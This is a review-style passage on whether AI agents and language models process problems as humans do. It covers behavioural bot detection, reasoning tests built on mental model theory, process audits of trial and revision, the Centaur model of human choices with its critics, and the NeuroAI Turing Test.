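Agrawal and Hardy identify themselves in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* as co-founders of Roundtable, where Rmus also works. In the summer of 2025 they launched the company's product, Proof of Human, which uses a visitor's behaviour to check whether the visitor is a person. The company therefore benefits if people and agents behave in measurably different ways. This is a reason to want other teams to repeat the work, though the authors also published the result least helpful to their business, that a very small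 model can match people on features it knows about.

The commercial aim matters more for the choice of features. Someone who wants to catch bots can use any difference between agents and humans, whatever its cause. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* lists perfect click precision and unnaturally consistent reaction times among the signs of an agent. Agrawal adds typing rhythm and the curve of a mouse's path, and argues that a detector need not work forever as long as forging human behaviour costs more than it is worth. A detector doesn't need to remove the effects of the interface, which may be the most reliable clues, but a psychologist who wants to know how an agent thinks would have to remove them first.

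Rmus and colleagues sampled only 97 people, so they can estimate averages reasonably well but can say much less about unusual players. A classifier trained on this sample might mistake a professional gambler who settled on deck C after three cards for a machine.

The agents are also out of date. Developers have released several stronger models since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody can tell from capability scores whether these do tasks more or less like people. One hint comes from Fernandez and colleagues, who ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each of their ten tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.66 for human signatures, compared with 0.49 for the four cheaper models. A single run is weak evidence, however, because in 28 of the 40 combinations of cheaper model and task, the same model scored zero for signatures in some sessions and above zero in others.

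## Tests of reasoning and of trial and revision

The thirty tasks in the Process Turing Test can show that agents and people work differently, but they are not based on a theory of which differences matter. Two other proposals start from a theory of the process and test whether a system follows it. In *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) ask whether a program reasons as people do, while Richardson and colleagues ask whether a solver works through a problem by trying, failing and revising.

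### Ann, who may be rich

Johnson-Laird and Ragni treat the program as a participant in a psychology study. They first give it inferences on which people's judgments differ from standard logic. If its answers differ significantly from people's, it does not reason like a human and the test ends. Otherwise they ask it to explain its answers, and if the explanations are human-like too, they examine its source code.

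One of their questions is about Ann, who is intelligent. Does it follow that she is intelligent or rich, or both?

In standard logic, "Ann is intelligent" implies "Ann is intelligent or rich, or both." The premise leaves two cases, one in which Ann is also rich and one in which she isn't, and the conclusion is true in both. Yet most people reject the inference. Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models explains this by supposing that people think about the possibilities a statement refers to. The conclusion refers to three possibilities, and Ann is rich in two of them, but the premise doesn't mention wealth. Khemlani (2024), in *Mental models explain how people reason about possibilities*, reports the general rule from a later paper by the same two researchers that correct inferences refer only to facts or possibilities that the premises refer to. "Correct" therefore has a different meaning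 here from "valid" in logic.

| The program's answer | What it would count as |
|---|---|
| Yes | Good logic, but evidence that the program does not reason like a human |
| No, because nothing suggests that Ann is rich | A human-like answer with a human-like explanation, so the testers go on to the code |
| No, because intelligent people are seldom rich | A human-like answer with the wrong kind of explanation |

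The testers could conclude very little from one answer, since a logic teacher might also say yes. They would need many inferences and a sample of people to see how often each answer occurs.

Tests of reasoning would also need to include inferences that people accept but that are logically invalid. From "It is cold or cloudy", people conclude that it is possibly cold. This inference is invalid in modal logic, the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily", because the premise would also be true on a cloudy day when cold was impossible. *Modality, probability, and mental models* (Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird, 2016) reports three experiments on such inferences, including the one from "A or B or both" to "possibly both". Most participants accepted them when the sentences were about sensible subjects such as space tourism.

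Another of Johnson-Laird and Ragni's examples is much less useful. They say that people infer "Few customers ate steak" from "Few customers ate steak or sole", and present this as a conflict with logic. But the conclusion follows on the usual meaning of "few", because if at most five customers ate either dish, then at most five ate steak.

It is also unclear whether these questions test reasoning or the understanding of language. Someone who tells you that a box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball probably doesn't know which, so you assume that either is possible. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) treats inferences from "or" as part of a wider human habit of going beyond what a sentence literally says, and notes that researchers disagree about how people arrive at them. A program that took "or" literally could fail the test even if it otherwise reasoned exactly as a person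 would.

### Language models as participants

Johnson-Laird and Ragni reported no results, but they were already confident that language models do not reason as people do. Other researchers have since run experiments that could serve as the first step they proposed.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same short texts to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one text, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. Did Paul get €50? Logically, the question is open, because Mary's sentence rules out only that Paul mowed the lawn and got nothing. People answered no in over 88 percent of such cases, as if "if" meant "only if". In another text, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but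 people concluded in about 57 percent of such cases that the pizza was there anyway.

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the logical meaning closely in both kinds of text. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only if". That reading works for the lawn example, but in the pizza example it makes the pizza depend on whether John is hungry. Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer to 97 percent of the lawn-type questions and 17 percent of the pizza-type ones. Under Johnson-Laird and Ragni's rules, most of these models would not proceed to the next stage.

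That verdict seems harsh on the twelve logical models. The questions began "Based on what Mary says", and a careful reader who took this as a request for what strictly follows would give the same answer as GPT-5. The scoring also treats one answer as correct even where people split 57 to 43. A model that always gave that answer would get full marks on those questions while varying much less than people do. The team tested the models in October and November 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

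A model can also make logical errors without reasoning more like a person. If lost keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, it plainly doesn't follow that they might be in both places at once. Yet *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which gives this example, found that almost all the models tested accepted an inference of this form.

Shared mistakes would be better evidence. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (a different Richardson), looked for them using the erotetic theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat what they are told as a question with several possible answers, and drop answers too early when new information seems to favour one of them. In an earlier experiment, people were told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king,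 or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They were then told that Sally has a king, and 60 percent concluded that Mary has an ace. This doesn't follow, because Sally could also have a king in the case where John has a queen.

The team generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a mistake and gave them to 38 models. Models that users rated higher were no more likely to be right, but when they were wrong, they were somewhat more likely to make the predicted mistake (a correlation of 0.36). Many models also made fewer of these mistakes when the premises came in the opposite order, and order affects people too. However, the study compared the models' answers with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same problems.

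Richardson, Kearns and colleagues are right not to infer anything about the mechanism. The erotetic theory and the theory of mental models describe different steps but make the same predictions for many problems. If psychologists cannot tell from people's answers which theory is right, they cannot tell from a model's answers which process it uses either.

### Explanations and source code

Asking the program to explain itself is supposed to narrow this down. But as with GPT-5's account of how it recognised AI writing, a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the answer, and studies have often found that models' written reasoning does not reflect how they reached their answers. Johnson-Laird and Ragni also printed the human-like explanation beside the Ann question, so a model trained on their article could repeat that explanation whatever its own method was.

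Huma Shah, who helped organise the Royal Society tests, replied in Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* that the Turing test already allows this kind of logical questioning. She is right, and Turing's examiner asked about the sonnet for much the same reason. Johnson-Laird and Ragni add a published pattern of human answers to compare with the program's answers, and an inspection of the program's code.

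They would look in the code for three components that they find in programs known to simulate human reasoning:

- an intuitive system for quick inferences
- a deliberative system that can withdraw a conclusion when evidence refutes it
- a system that adjusts the meaning of words like "or" to the context

If the program has these components, they call the evidence "decisive". If it works on quite different principles, it fails.

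This could work for a program like GPS, whose rules an engineer can read. The code of a language model mostly describes how to multiply and add very large arrays of numbers. Everything the model has learned is in those numbers, so the code would be the same if they were random and the model produced gibberish. Johnson-Laird and Ragni accept that the answer for a system built on deep learning is "equivocal", at least until another algorithm can explain how the system reasons. At present, then, a language model can fail their test but not pass it.

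A person could not either, if the testers treated them the same way. The paper compares reading the code to a brain-imaging study, but a brain scan does not provide a readable list of components.

An Ars Technica report, which Low (2023) reposted in *If AI Made the Turing Test Obsolete*, criticized the proposal for leaving the code inspection unclear and said that different evaluators might reach different verdicts. Evaluators might also disagree about what to look for, since psychologists have not settled how people reason. Oaksford, Over and Cruz, in *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, favour an account based on probability. They point out that the inferences valid in mental model theory used to be exactly those valid in classical logic, until supporters of the theory fundamentally revised it. An examiner who relied on the older version would have counted the inference about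 Ann as valid. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have defended the revision, but it shows how much the result of the test depends on which version of the theory the examiner uses.

The best model of human reasoning may not have components that an examiner could recognise. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found, in four experiments on how people work out hidden logical rules, that language models fitted people's learning better than symbolic programs with logical concepts built in. A good fit still mostly shows that outputs match, but it would be odd to fail a network for not resembling a symbolic program if the network predicts people better.

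### A cycle with seven features

Richardson and colleagues avoid the problem of unreadable code by describing the process at a level an observer can see. In their account, a solver tries something and meets resistance from the material or from other people. If the resistance shows that the solver has misunderstood the problem, the solver reframes it. The solver then revises its attempt and tries again.

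Someone fitting a shelf into an alcove might measure the front, cut a board to that width and find that it jams halfway in. Shaving a little off the board and trying again would be revision. If they instead realised that the walls aren't parallel and made a paper template to match the alcove's shape rather than its width, that would be reframing. According to the paper, current AI systems lack this part of the cycle.

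They describe the cycle through seven features.

| Feature | What the solver does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Makes attempts that can fail, and uses the failures | Trying several wordings of an email |
| Extension over time | Returns to the problem on separate occasions and reworks what it did before | Mulling over a hard decision for days |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices when a problem is badly specified and resists settling too soon | Saying "I'm not sure yet" and finding out more |
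| Feedback from the material | Lets the material change the course of the work | Adjusting a recipe by taste |
| Framing | Judges which problems and moves are worthwhile | Sensing which task on a busy day matters |
| Accountability to others | Answers objections, and changes course when they are sound | Defending a plan to colleagues |
| Formation | Changes through the work, often in ways it can't put into words | Growing into a parent's judgement |

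Two solvers match to the extent that they share these seven features, even if very different mechanisms produce them. The paper's term for this is "strong equivalence", but this report reserves that term for Pylyshyn's stricter meaning, so "seven-feature match" is a clearer label. Rmus and colleagues measured a different kind of match, because their process features change from task to task, while these seven are supposed to apply to any problem.

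### Four probes, and one of them worked through

The paper proposes process audits to measure the features. A tester gives people and machines the same task, records everything they do, and scores the records with the same rubric. A person's record would be a think-aloud transcript, like those Newell and Simon collected, and a machine's would be a log of its steps. The paper suggests four probes.

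| Probe | What the tester does | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | Asks for a single answer without giving enough information | Noticing this, considering other framings and holding off |
| Mid-task change | Adds new information partway through | Revising the approach |
| Challenge in dialogue | Disputes the solver's current answer | Dealing with the substance of the objection, instead of giving in or just writing more |
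| Return after a delay | Sets the same or a related problem in a later session, with any stored record removed | Using what the first session taught |

The authors would run the return after a delay as their first probe. Suppose a person and an AI agent each have to draw up a week's rota for a clinic. Both start by filling Monday's shifts and work forwards. When they reach Friday, the only nurse left never works Fridays. Both start again with the hardest shifts and succeed.

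A month later, the tester gives the person and the agent another clinic's rota and takes away their notes. The person goes straight to the hardest shifts, perhaps without remembering why. That would count as evidence of extension over time and formation. The agent's network has not changed since the first session, so it begins with Monday again. If the tester let the agent keep its notes, it could read "do the hardest shifts first" and follow it, but Richardson and colleagues would score that as looking something up. An agent that updated its own network as it worked might pass without notes.

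The tester would need a control for both the people and the agent, because some people start with the hardest shifts the first time they see a rota, and a fresh copy of the agent might too. The evidence of learning is the difference between solvers who took part in the first session and similar solvers who did not.

Existing benchmarks cover parts of the other three probes, including whether an agent declines to act when it should and whether it keeps a correct answer when repeatedly challenged. Nobody has yet used them to compare people and machines on the seven features.

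### How the authors rate current systems

Richardson and colleagues rated nine kinds of AI system on each feature. The systems range from prompting methods of 2022 and 2023 to coding agents, agents that modify their own code, and "AI scientists" that propose and rank hypotheses. They judged whether each kind carries out the feature, only displays it (the output looks as if the feature were there), or lacks it. The table gives the number of each rating.

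| Feature | Carry it out | Only display it | Lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Extension over time | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Engagement with uncertainty | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Feedback from the material | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Framing | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Accountability to others | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Formation | 0 | 3 | 6 |

No kind of system shows more than two of the seven features. Coding agents get credit for trial and revision and for feedback because they run their code, read the errors and revise the code. They don't get credit for framing because when a test fails, they change their plan but not their understanding of the task. Reasoning models get credit for trial and revision only on problems hard enough to need intermediate steps.

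The paper rates systems in which several agents debate a question as only displaying accountability. It cites research on similar agents, whose debates on average left their beliefs unchanged, so a simple majority vote did about as well. This is one of the paper's better-supported ratings because it depends on what the debate changed, not on how it sounded.

All the ratings are expert opinion, based on published research and on how each kind of system works rather than on running the audits. Other raters might disagree, particularly because most real products combine several of the nine kinds.

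The table also has no row for people. The examples of human problem solving include mathematicians, inventors and painters, who may show all seven features over a career, but someone with an hour to finish a spreadsheet may show two or three. Until testers check a sample of ordinary people for these features, we can't tell how far below the human reference a score of two is.

### Carried out or only displayed

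It is easiest to tell carrying out a feature from displaying it when the feature is trial and revision. A tester can check whether the failed attempts happened and whether they affected the final answer, for instance by altering one and seeing if the answer changes. If the model would have given the same answer regardless of the attempts, it only displayed trial and revision.

The line between display and engagement is much harder to draw for uncertainty. Some systems point out ambiguities, decline to answer or ask a question. The paper counts all of this as display, because the systems treat uncertainty as a reason to stop instead of continuing to work with it. Yet an agent earns credit on the ill-posed problem probe for noticing the gap, considering other framings and holding off on an answer. If an agent did all three, a critic could accept this as engagement with uncertainty or dismiss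 it as a more elaborate display, and the seven definitions give no way to decide which is right. If raters choose "display" because they know that the solver is a language model, they have assumed what the audit was meant to find out.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, see the same danger in the word "mimicry", which can presuppose that a system is only imitating. They would decide whether it is by checking its architecture for the mechanism that the ability normally requires. For a neural network, this check has the same problem as Johnson-Laird and Ragni's third step.

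A more practical remedy would be to set the criteria before the audit and hide from the raters which records came from people. The auditors would then have to accept the result, even if a language model earned credit for a feature that its critics were sure it lacked. Richardson and colleagues seem willing to accept such a result in one case, since they say only a behavioural test can show whether agents that update their own networks really approach new problems differently.

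### Whether good inquiry has to be human-like

A machine might investigate a question very well without these seven features. For example, if it finds the right answer on its first attempt, it has no failed attempts to revise. Subasioglu and Subasioglu stress that whether a machine thinks as people do is logically independent of whether it thinks as well as they do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in Communications of the ACM. She thinks it could be desirable for a machine to form abstractions in its own way when searching vast amounts of data for a discovery, but that a machine that drives among people needs to understand the world as they do.

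Richardson and colleagues reply that they claim only that many kinds of solver share the same process, not that all intelligence is human-like. When a honeybee swarm needs a new nest, scouts visit possible sites, dance to recruit others and send stop signals to bees dancing for rival sites. The swarm commits to a site only as the evidence builds up. A slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system, strengthens productive paths, prunes the rest, and avoids places where it senses its own slime. Richardson and colleagues find part of the same cycle in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through action and feedback.

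This is a good answer to the charge that their standard is narrowly human. It does not show that good inquiry *requires* the cycle, since many solvers could share a method that a machine doesn't need. It also makes a seven-feature match weaker evidence of human-like thinking, because if a swarm of bees can have the features, a machine that has them may resemble the bees more than us.

The paper also applies a more lenient standard to animals than to machines. Its examples of extension over time include trails that animals build up in their surroundings, but it gives no credit for an agent's notes because the agent itself does not carry them. An ant colony might also fail the return probe if its trails were washed away. Similarly, the paper accepts natural selection as the source of a bee's standard for a good nest, but it denies AI systems credit for framing partly because a person sets the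 objective. The trails may belong to the colony in a way that the notes don't belong to the agent, but the paper would need to explain why. Without that explanation, it should count both the trails and the notes, or neither.

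## Centaur and whether predicting human choices shows human-like processing

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments, usually more accurately than the models psychologists designed for those experiments. It also came closest to people on process features in the Process Turing Test, though a gap remained. Richardson and colleagues still consider it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, because they think it matches people's choices without arriving at them in the same way.

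### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, in its 70-billion-parameter version. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. For example, a turn in a gambling task became a sentence that gave the key the person pressed and the points they won. The collection, called Psych-101, consists largely of learning and decision-making tasks.

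The team then trained the model to predict the choices in these texts. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained an added set 0.15 percent as large. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. A lower score is better. Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 percent. The table shows this percentage in brackets.

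| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | No model available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialised model used the same parameter values for everybody, while Centaur received each person's session so far and could adjust to their habits. In the third row, the specialised model also used values fitted to a task with two options, which helps to explain why it did little better than guessing among three options.

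The new cover story for the two-step task used magic carpets instead of the usual rockets. Psych-101 included the rocket version but not the carpet version. In the rocket version, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70 percent of the time and to the other rocket's planet 30 percent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a rocket lands on its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while someone who plans will switch to the rocket that usually goes to that planet.

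Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it. This is a harder test because the model can't base its choices on a real person's earlier ones. In the two-step task, some runs looked like planning, some like repeating rewarded choices, and some like a mixture of the two. People's sessions vary in the same way. In a two-option gambling task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

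### Predicting brain activity

Centaur's internal activity also helped predict human brain activity. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people doing the two-step task and fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single layer.

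Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a brain and a model following the same game will both carry information about it, such as whether the last choice won treasure. A regression can therefore link the two even if they use that information in different ways. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also report that language models without Centaur's training showed high similarity to brain data, with a procedure that doesn't use the models' internal activity. The scans show that training on choices added information useful for predicting brain activity, but not that Centaur and people go through the same steps.

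### What Binz and colleagues claim

Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour" in any experiment that researchers can put into words. They conclude more generally that researchers can discover "computational models that capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains". They call this a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave it to future research to turn the model into such a theory.

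Centaur's developers do not claim to have found the mechanism of human thought, but they call the model a "foundation model of human cognition", a phrase from the title of the 2024 preprint, *Centaur*. According to Orr and colleagues, the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published paper softened that claim.

Binz and colleagues expected a hostile reception, recalling an old worry that specialists would attack any unified model like "killer bees". They also recall the idea of a cognitive decathlon as a fairer way to judge such a model. They count their 160 experiments as 16 decathlons, all of which Centaur won. Mueller's decathlon would eventually have required agents to do the tasks themselves, with typical human errors and timing, whereas Centaur was mostly tested on how well it predicted a person's next choice.

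### Removing the instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur needs information about the task to predict human choices. For the four tasks on which it fits people best, they changed the text it received and measured how well it still predicted the same choices.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
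|---|---|
| The record of the session without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with a false instruction always to output "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the list of choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate. They add that Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it uses the context to some extent.

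The bottom row is their best evidence. Imagine a task with two keys in which people repeat their last choice 80 percent of the time. A program that knows only this habit would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50,

which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 in Binz and colleagues' main test. A good score can therefore come from knowing almost nothing about how people weigh up the options.

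The other two rows are harder to interpret. A session record still shows what the person saw, pressed and won, so a reader could work out most of the task from it. The record after the false instruction to press J shows someone who often presses other keys, so anyone predicting that person's next move would soon conclude that they were ignoring the rule. Centaur's failure to answer "J" could therefore be good prediction, but it would be a clear failure in a simulated participant, since most people told to press J would do so. Liu and Ding could have tested Centaur as a simulated participant by letting it generate every choice itself, with no human record to contradict the instruction.

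Live Science asked the Centaur team about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication. The best defence of Centaur is in its original paper, because a model that had only memorised its training data should have failed on the tasks with magic carpets and a third option. This defence is incomplete, since people repeat rewarded choices in many tasks, and a model that had learned this one habit would do fairly well on new ones. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither project, told Live Science that the broader programme "is not refuted" but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof. His assessment seems right for a study of four tasks.

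### Taking part or predicting a story

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, the same critics (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) hold Centaur to Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence. They imagine a demon, named after Pylyshyn, that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure the performer uses. The demon compares Centaur's 160 experiments in all 12,720 possible pairs and finds the two tasks identical every time. In each one, Centaur receives the start of a story about somebody in an experiment and predicts how it continues. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur does one task with 160 openings, so it is not a general model of cognition.

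This argument depends heavily on how detailed the description is. ACT-R also repeats one cycle for every task, so a demon that recorded only "picks a matching rule and fires it" would find all of ACT-R's tasks identical too. Centaur's network might carry out quite different steps for a memory task and a gamble, but the demon's description is too coarse to show whether it does.

Orr and colleagues (2025) make a stronger point about the text descriptions that Centaur receives in place of the original tasks. In a go/no-go task, people see a colour and must either press a key quickly or hold back. This is difficult because they have to stop a movement that has almost begun. Centaur completes sentences such as "You see colour1 and press nothing", which requires no such restraint. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text version. If people behaved differently with the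 text than at the screen, a model of the text version might not accurately describe what people do at the screen.

Other critics found that Centaur lacks some human limits. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes complaints that it recalls more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* likewise reports considerable differences from people in short-term memory and reaction time. The digit recall is stronger evidence against human-like processing, since limited memory explains many of the mistakes people make. Centaur's reaction times are only numbers it predicts as part of the text, so they do not measure how long it takes to perform a task.

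### Scoring the structure

Da Pelo and colleagues try to put a number on how far a model's design follows psychological theory. For the two-step task, they derive four requirements from research on how people learn from rewards:

- updating its estimates after each reward
- keeping the first choice in memory until the reward arrives
- having a limited memory, of about three or four items
- planning from the odds of reaching each planet

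Centaur meets only the memory requirement in the second line, which carries a weight of 1/6. Its structural score is therefore 1/6, and the remaining 5/6 counts as "functional", meaning that the model at best produces the right behaviour without the required mechanism. The ratio of the two is

(5/6) / (1/6 + 0.01) = 4.7,

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero for models that meet no requirement. Any ratio above 1 indicates that the design departs from the theory.

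The score makes the standard explicit, but it depends on disputed judgements. Centaur gets no credit for learning because its parameters stay fixed during a session, although its predictions can change after each reward in the text. It gets no credit for planning because it has no explicit planning component, although Da Pelo and colleagues accept that its behaviour can look planned. Llama has the same design and would presumably score the same, so the score cannot show whether training on human choices made Centaur's processing steps more like people's.

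Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five general language models a description of the two-step task and found that the models predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur reportedly does. If this result is correct, Centaur's special training would explain little of its fit to human choices. But the researchers estimated each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times at a setting meant to produce the same answer every time, so much of the variation in answers may have come from the hosting software. They rightly call the comparison descriptive.

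### Imitating one person's thinking

Centaur's tests mostly examine how groups of people choose. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, asked whether models can learn one person's way of thinking and apply it to something new. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and divided the introductions into background, motivation, approach and solution. A model received a researcher's papers on earlier topics and had to work out how that researcher would tackle a problem from their most recent topic. Copying a favourite method or phrase should help little because the topic has changed.

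Three senior doctoral students rated 100 outputs from each setup. When GPT-5.1 had only the earlier topics, the students judged that 2 percent of its outputs successfully transferred the researcher's thinking pattern. Another 51 percent only imitated past research, 38 percent were failed attempts to go further, and 9 percent were unrelated to the researcher. With papers on the new topic, successful transfers rose only to 4 percent. Qwen3-235B's success rates in the same two setups were 0 and 1 percent.

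Automatic ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest that the models made little use of the earlier papers. Gemini 2.5 scored 3.81 for matching the researcher's way of framing problems when it had no papers, 3.54 with a stranger's papers and 3.78 with the researcher's own. GPT-5.1 improved slightly, from 4.16 with no papers to 4.26 with the researcher's own. When Gu and colleagues trained one Llama model on data from all the researchers, its wording overlapped more with the real introductions, but its framing score fell from 3.03 to 2.81.

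These results are good evidence that wording can be similar even when nothing deeper transfers. They are weaker evidence about human cognition, because researchers write introductions as polished arguments after the work is done, often with help from colleagues. The raters agreed only moderately, and Gu and colleagues report no human comparison. A close collaborator might also struggle to predict how a researcher would approach an unfamiliar topic.

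### Tests that could separate prediction from mechanism

Testing a model on new people guards against memorising individuals, but the experiment's regularities stay the same, so any shortcut based on them still works. New cover stories and new tasks remove some shortcuts, though a flexible model can still predict choices well by using habits that people show across many tasks.

More informative tests change something that should matter to the human process and check whether the model's responses change as people's do. Sternberg did this by lengthening his lists of digits. For Centaur, a researcher could reverse an instruction, reword a question so that it means something else, or add a second task that overloads human memory. Richardson and colleagues cite research on moral judgement in which slight rewording changed what the task meant to people without a matching change in the model's responses.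 In such tests, the model should generate its own choices, and the researcher should compare errors and process features that were not used to train it.

Centaur's fit to real people would be very weak evidence of a human mechanism if the same network could equally well fit behaviour that no human shows. Orr and colleagues note that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused, yet they expect that Centaur could learn this pattern if the training data contained it. Researchers could check by training the network on invented participants who behave in ways no human does.

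Passing all these tests would support a process match on the things measured. Strong equivalence would still require evidence about the basic operations.

### What a good predictor is useful for

A model can help psychologists find a mechanism behind human choices even if it doesn't use that mechanism itself. Binz and colleagues show how with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts liked each one. Some experts were more reliable than others.

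DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Some choices evidently followed predictable patterns that the rule did not capture.

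The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, one that counts all experts equally and one that gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. The original rule always favours B, by two votes to one. If the unequal weights get 70 percent of the say, the scores are

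A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00

B: 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86

and A wins. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a psychologist can read every step of it.

Binz and colleagues scored the revised model on the same data they had used to revise it, so it needs a test on new participants. But the team used Centaur's predictions only to find the choices their explanation had missed. This required the predictions to be accurate, even if Centaur reached them in a way no person would.

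## Evidence from inside the system

Behaviour alone doesn't settle how a system works, so some researchers also look inside it. They can compare the activity of a model's artificial neurons with recordings from brains. They can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. That text is strictly an output, but the model also uses it as input as it continues, so it may show some of the steps toward the answer.

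### The NeuroAI Turing Test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for neural networks used as models of the brain. The model must behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity must be as similar to a brain's as brain activity is between two individuals. This is a more attainable version of Harnad's T4.

The standard is how closely one individual's brain responses match another's, because no two brains respond identically to the same picture and every human would fail a test that demanded a perfect match. Many benchmarks instead use the agreement between repeated recordings from one individual. That agreement is usually higher than the agreement between individuals, so a model can seem to fall far short when another individual's brain would do no better.

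To run the test, researchers show the same pictures to several individuals and to the model, and choose a measure of distance, M. If Xᵢ is the activity of individual i and Xₘ is the model's, they get two sets of numbers:

between individuals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair i and j

between the model and individuals: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every i

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

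Researchers usually choose one of two ways to compare activity. In linear prediction, they fit a weighted sum of the model's units to a neuron's responses to, say, 80 pictures, then use the same weights to predict its responses to 20 others. The neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to those 20, and the individual's score is the median over all the neurons.

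Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which needs no fitting, measures how differently a system responds to each pair of pictures, then correlates the results for two systems. Suppose a person's responses differ by 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.8 for a cat and a car, and 0.9 for a dog and a car. If the model's differences are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is 0.98, even if the person's neurons and the model's units have nothing else in common.

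Noise in the recordings lowers these scores, so researchers correct for it. If two people's RSA score is 0.42, and each person's score against their own repeat recording is 0.7, the corrected score is

0.42 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.60.

Here is an invented test with four people and two models, where a higher score means greater similarity.

| Comparison | Corrected scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each person with each other person | 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62 |
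| Model A with each person | 0.57, 0.60, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Model B with each person | 0.41, 0.44, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 |

Model A falls inside the range between people and passes this part of the test. Model B's four scores are all lower than the six scores between people. If all ten came from the same distribution, this would happen by chance only once in 210 times, so Model B fails. (The calculation treats the scores as independent, which is not quite right because each person appears in several of them.)

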